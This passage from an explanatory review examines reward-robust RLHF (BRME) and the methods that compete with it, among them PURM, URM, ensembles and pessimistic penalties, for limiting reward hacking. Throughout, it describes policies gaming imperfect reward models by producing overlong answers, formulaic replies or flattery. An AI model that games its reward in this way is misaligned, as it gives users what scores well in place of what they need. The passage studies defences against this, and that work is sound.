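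Later research suggests that the harm from random rewards depends on the model and the prompts. Much of it concerns tasks such as maths, where a program can check the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings. One group reported large gains on a maths benchmark after training Qwen-Math models on random rewards, though several other model families did not improve as much. Another group found no consistent benefit and sometimes worse performance.

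*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested checkpoints from different stages of a model's earlier training. The early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, while some from a later stage reached high accuracy with random rewards. The proposed explanation is that random rewards can by chance reinforce useful behaviour the model already produces.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of random rewards depends entirely on the prompts. In its experiments, random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's outputs more random, and its abilities collapsed. Yan and colleagues also used a broad mix of prompts, which may be why performance fell in their test.

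Reward-Robust RLHF calls fully random rewards the worst that a poorly trained reward model can produce, but a consistent error can be worse. Random errors partly cancel out over many responses, while a reward model that always overrates long answers pushes the policy toward longer answers at every step.

### A better reward or a stronger penalty?

The narrower range of rewards could also explain the main results. In the formula for the best policy, the reward appears only as r/β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 2 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If the rewards shrink to 1 and 0, that falls to 73%, the same as if β had risen to 2 instead.

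Yan and colleagues report that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, so the KL penalty may have been effectively stronger in runs with λ below 1, even with β unchanged. A stronger penalty can limit reward hacking without any information about which responses the reward model overrates. Raising β in standard RLHF might therefore have produced some of the benefit that the researchers attribute to robustness.

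The scores do not fit this explanation neatly either. A stronger penalty should keep a policy closer to its starting point, but the runs with λ below 1 moved further from the starting model's average score, and upwards. Standard RLHF averaged 62.8 after 200 steps and 63.0 after 800, so there is no sign that it reached 64 and then fell back, though it could have done so between the two tests. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to how far a policy has moved.

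Researchers could separate the explanations by also running standard RLHF at several values of β and, in other runs, with the nominal reward rescaled to the same spread as the hedged one. They would need to measure each policy's KL divergence from the reference model and estimate its true reward, as Gao and colleagues did with a gold reward model. If λ = 0.4 earned more true reward than standard RLHF at the same divergence, a stronger penalty could not account for the difference. Yan and colleagues did not make this comparison.

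## Did later work confirm the method, and what can it not catch?

The most direct outside test of BRME came from Sun and colleagues, who in 2025 compared it with their own competing method, the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), and several other reward models. They trained all the reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets. They then used each one to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with PPO on prompts from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against GPT-4o's. Before PPO, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons. The table gives each policy's highest win rate, the training step at which it reached that rate, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

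| Reward used in training | RewardBench accuracy | Step of peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 82.9% | 640 | 49.1% |
| RRM (augmented data) | 82.5% | 576 | 49.2% |
| Mean of five models | 84.8% | 896 | 47.0% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 84.0% | 896 | 47.8% |
| Minimum of five models | 82.4% | 896 | 50.3% |
| BRME | 81.4% | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 84.2% | 960 | 54.7% |

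BRME's policy peaked later than the one trained on a standard reward model, but its peak was 8.4 points lower. The later peak is weak evidence in BRME's favor, because a policy that just learns more slowly would also peak later.

Sun and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and they report neither the λ they used for BRME nor its scale constant α. A small α would act like a stronger KL penalty and slow learning. They did try several weights for PURM's penalty. With no penalty, PURM did about as well as the standard reward model, and at five times the chosen weight the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. A poor choice of λ or α might have held BRME back in the same way.

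The win rates are also limited by having only one result per method, with no error bars. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed not to penalize answers for being long, so the test could miss a common form of reward hacking. Still, 8.4 points is a large gap, and comparing whole answers is closer to human preference than the multiple-choice benchmarks on which Yan and colleagues found a gain of about one point.

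The problem is more likely to lie in BRME's heads than in taking the minimum, since the minimum of five separately trained models slightly beat the standard reward model. BRME had the lowest overall accuracy on RewardBench, although it did best on the hardest chat comparisons, scoring 52.7% where guessing would give 50%. Yan and colleagues had found BRME slightly more accurate than an ordinary reward model, but on different data.

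### What the uncertainty tests measured

PURM learns its σ by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice, averaged over a normal distribution of the difference between the two rewards, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

Suppose PURM wrongly scores the preferred response two points lower than the other. If the curve has no spread, PURM gives the annotator's choice a probability of 12%. With a standard deviation of 2, the average probability rises to 22%, because the curve includes many cases in which the preferred response scores higher. If PURM correctly scores the preferred response two points higher, the same spread lowers the probability from 88% to 78%. Training therefore widens PURM's curves on pairs that it gets wrong, whereas BRME's loss narrows BRME's curves everywhere.

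In PURM, Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much a response's bell curve overlaps with the curves of other responses, rather than by σ itself. The overlap ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (identical curves). During PPO, they subtract ten times the average overlap from the response's mean reward.

Two tests compared PURM's uncertainty estimates with BRME's σ. The first reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty should be highest when half the labels are reversed, since the labels then carry no information, and should fall again as the reversed labels become a consistent majority. PURM's estimates followed this pattern, but BRME's σ did not. The second test compared ordinary chat with unfamiliar material: mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. PURM was more uncertain about the unfamiliar material, while BRME's σ was about the same for both. Disagreement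 among five separate reward models, another measure of uncertainty, also failed both tests.

The results for BRME are expected, given its loss. The results for PURM are less convincing than they look, because overlap also rises when the means move closer together, even if σ stays the same. Reversing half the labels makes them random, so a model trained on them cannot tell good responses from bad ones and gives them all similar scores. Overlap would therefore peak at that point even if σ never changed. For PURM, Sun and colleagues measured only overlap, so they have not shown that its σ is informative.

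Using overlap also leaves a gap in the defence against reward hacking. If two responses each have a σ of 1 and their means are six points apart, their overlap is only about 0.01. A response that scores far above all the others is therefore treated as certain and receives almost no penalty, although a hacked response is likely to have an exceptionally high score.

### Errors that every head shares

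The minimum helps only if the heads make different mistakes. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much reward models' mistakes differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

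On comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They diverged when the researchers used them to choose responses or to train the model that writes them. When one model picked the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining tended to rate its choice highly, while models with different pretraining rated it significantly lower. Two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 summaries or dialogue responses.

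Ensembles with different pretraining gave better results than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. But some errors appeared in every member. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote too much. Dialogue policies overused a formulaic way of answering. Different pretraining alone was not enough to remove these errors because the reward models had all learned from the same preference data.

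These models were small by today's standards, but the problem should be worse for BRME because its heads share a base network and a first-stage reward model. Suppose a common error makes all five heads overrate a response by 3 points, and each head also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest head still overrates the response by about 2.4 points on average. At λ = 0.4, the hedged score overrates it by about 2.65 points, so the hedge removes only about 12% of the error.

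Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully prevent reward hacking if all the heads make similar errors, and that better reward models and training data are likely to matter most in the long run. They propose combining reward models built on different base models and trained on different data, and adding scores from a model such as GPT-4.

As a first step, they compared five reward models built on Llama 3, Qwen2 and three sizes of Baichuan2. The models' average scores ranged from −0.98 to 6.70, so taking the minimum of the raw scores would mostly select whichever model scored lowest in general. They proposed normalising each model's scores by its mean and standard deviation on HH-RLHF to put them on a common scale. They did not train a policy with the combined models because it would have taken too much compute.

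The proposal addresses the right problem, but subtracting one overall mean does not remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. Taking the minimum also lets a less accurate model lower a score as much as a more accurate one, and the five models' accuracy ranged from 79% to 95%. Not every added source would be independent, either. GPT-4 produced the feedback in UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on that dataset may share GPT-4's biases.

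### Where the fixed mix fits

Researchers have since tried to explain when each way of combining scores makes sense. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of the usual rules from one formula. They start from a probability distribution p over the possible rewards for a response, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary opponent can shift probability towards the low rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and p. With that cost included, the lowest value the opponent can reach is

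−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If β is very large, shifting probability is penalized too heavily to help the opponent, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a variance penalty. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty, but the two could differ.

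In the earlier example, four reward models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it 7. The formula gives 2.82 at β = 10, 2.22 at β = 1 and 2.02 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the bell-curve version is the variance rule used earlier, and it gives 1, which is lower than any of the five scores. The rule assumes that rewards spread equally far in both directions, so one suspiciously high score implies that very low rewards are possible too.

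Hahami and colleagues cite reward-robust RLHF but do not say how its fixed mix of the nominal reward and the lowest head's reward relates to their formula. The mix comes from a different opponent than theirs and is not a special case of the formula. This opponent must leave λ of the probability on the nominal reward but can move the remaining 1 − λ to any head without penalty. It will choose the head with the lowest reward, and the resulting average is the hedged score.

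The two opponents respond differently to the number of heads that give a low score. Suppose the nominal reward is 2 and λ is 0.4. If one of the other four heads scores the response 0 and the rest score it 2, the hedged score is 0.8, and it is still 0.8 if all four score it 0. Hahami and colleagues' formula at β = 1 gives 1.18 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. The fixed mix ignores how many heads give the low score, which is useful information if their errors are at least partly independent.

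The mix can also be less cautious than plain averaging, because the nominal reward comes from one head and may be well above the mean. In the earlier worked example, response A had a nominal reward of 1.8, a mean of 1.02 and a lowest score of −0.2. For any λ above 0.61, its hedged score is higher than its mean, which cannot happen with Hahami and colleagues' formula.

Their paper has no experiments, and the formula depends on a good estimate of the distribution. They calculate that with only five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. They also stress that a variance penalty helps only if the variance reflects real uncertainty about the reward.

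### Better estimates of uncertainty

A team that included four of BRME's authors soon tried using uncertainty without a worst-case score. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) of Lou and colleagues predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and measures uncertainty as the sum of the variances. URME, an ensemble of three such models, can measure uncertainty by the largest gap between their scores. When trained by maximum likelihood, both versions were more uncertain about arithmetic, which the researchers used as a stand-in for unfamiliar material.

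In their PPO experiment, Lou and colleagues penalised only responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. With no penalty, the trained policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. All three thresholds they tried gave better results, and the most permissive gave the best. They suggest that the stricter thresholds left too few acceptable responses to learn from.

They also tested URM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. They used URM to choose the preferred response in each pair. The policy did badly when trained on all the pairs, but when they kept only the half with the lowest uncertainty, it did better than a policy trained with the reward model recommended for that setup. These results favour ignoring or penalising uncertain scores, but they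 did not compare this approach with BRME.

*RewardUQ* studied what improves the uncertainty estimates. It compared four methods on base models of up to 32 billion parameters. The methods included small heads on a frozen language model and ensembles that adjust the whole network. No method was consistently best. The base model's size and earlier training mattered most, and small heads did much better on a base model already trained as a reward model.

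This favours BRME's two-stage training, which gives its heads such a base. However, the heads in *RewardUQ* learned directly from the preference labels, and an extra loss term kept each head close to its own random starting point so that they remained different. BRME has neither feature. *RewardUQ* did not test BRME. It also did not train policies, so its results don't show how much reward hacking better estimates would prevent.

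### Does caution help?

Two papers from 2026 report conflicting results on whether caution reduces reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that it can make reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each version further on the average score from three reward models and tested its true accuracy on GSM8K maths problems. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward-model score, relative to its starting value, was ahead of true accuracy. It rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

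This is weak evidence. Three results would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. The gap between score and accuracy was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means accuracy was ahead. For the lowest β it fell to −3 million, which suggests the researchers were dividing by a starting value close to zero. They also increased the KL penalty in the second stage along with β, so the experiment does not separate the effect of cautious early training from that of a stronger later penalty. Since they used the average of the reward models throughout, it does not test a worst-case reward either.

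The evidence for caution is stronger, though it comes from choosing among responses rather than training a policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They then used best-of-n sampling with up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

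On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% when the reward model alone selected responses, then fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. The penalty also helped on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, although the network had trained only on GSM8K responses. Accuracy there at 512 responses was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. It was 22.1% when the researchers ignored the reward and picked the most familiar response, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks.

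Some of the gain may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that their penalty favours responses in the required format, and a correct answer in the wrong format could count as a mistake. Best-of-n sampling is also an easier test than PPO, because the policy can't learn to evade the penalty.

Their approach could still catch some errors that BRME would miss. It does not rely on disagreement between heads, so it can penalise an unfamiliar response even when every head gives it the same inflated score. But it will not correct a reward model that has learned to favour apologies or flattery that are common in its training data, because responses containing them look ordinary.
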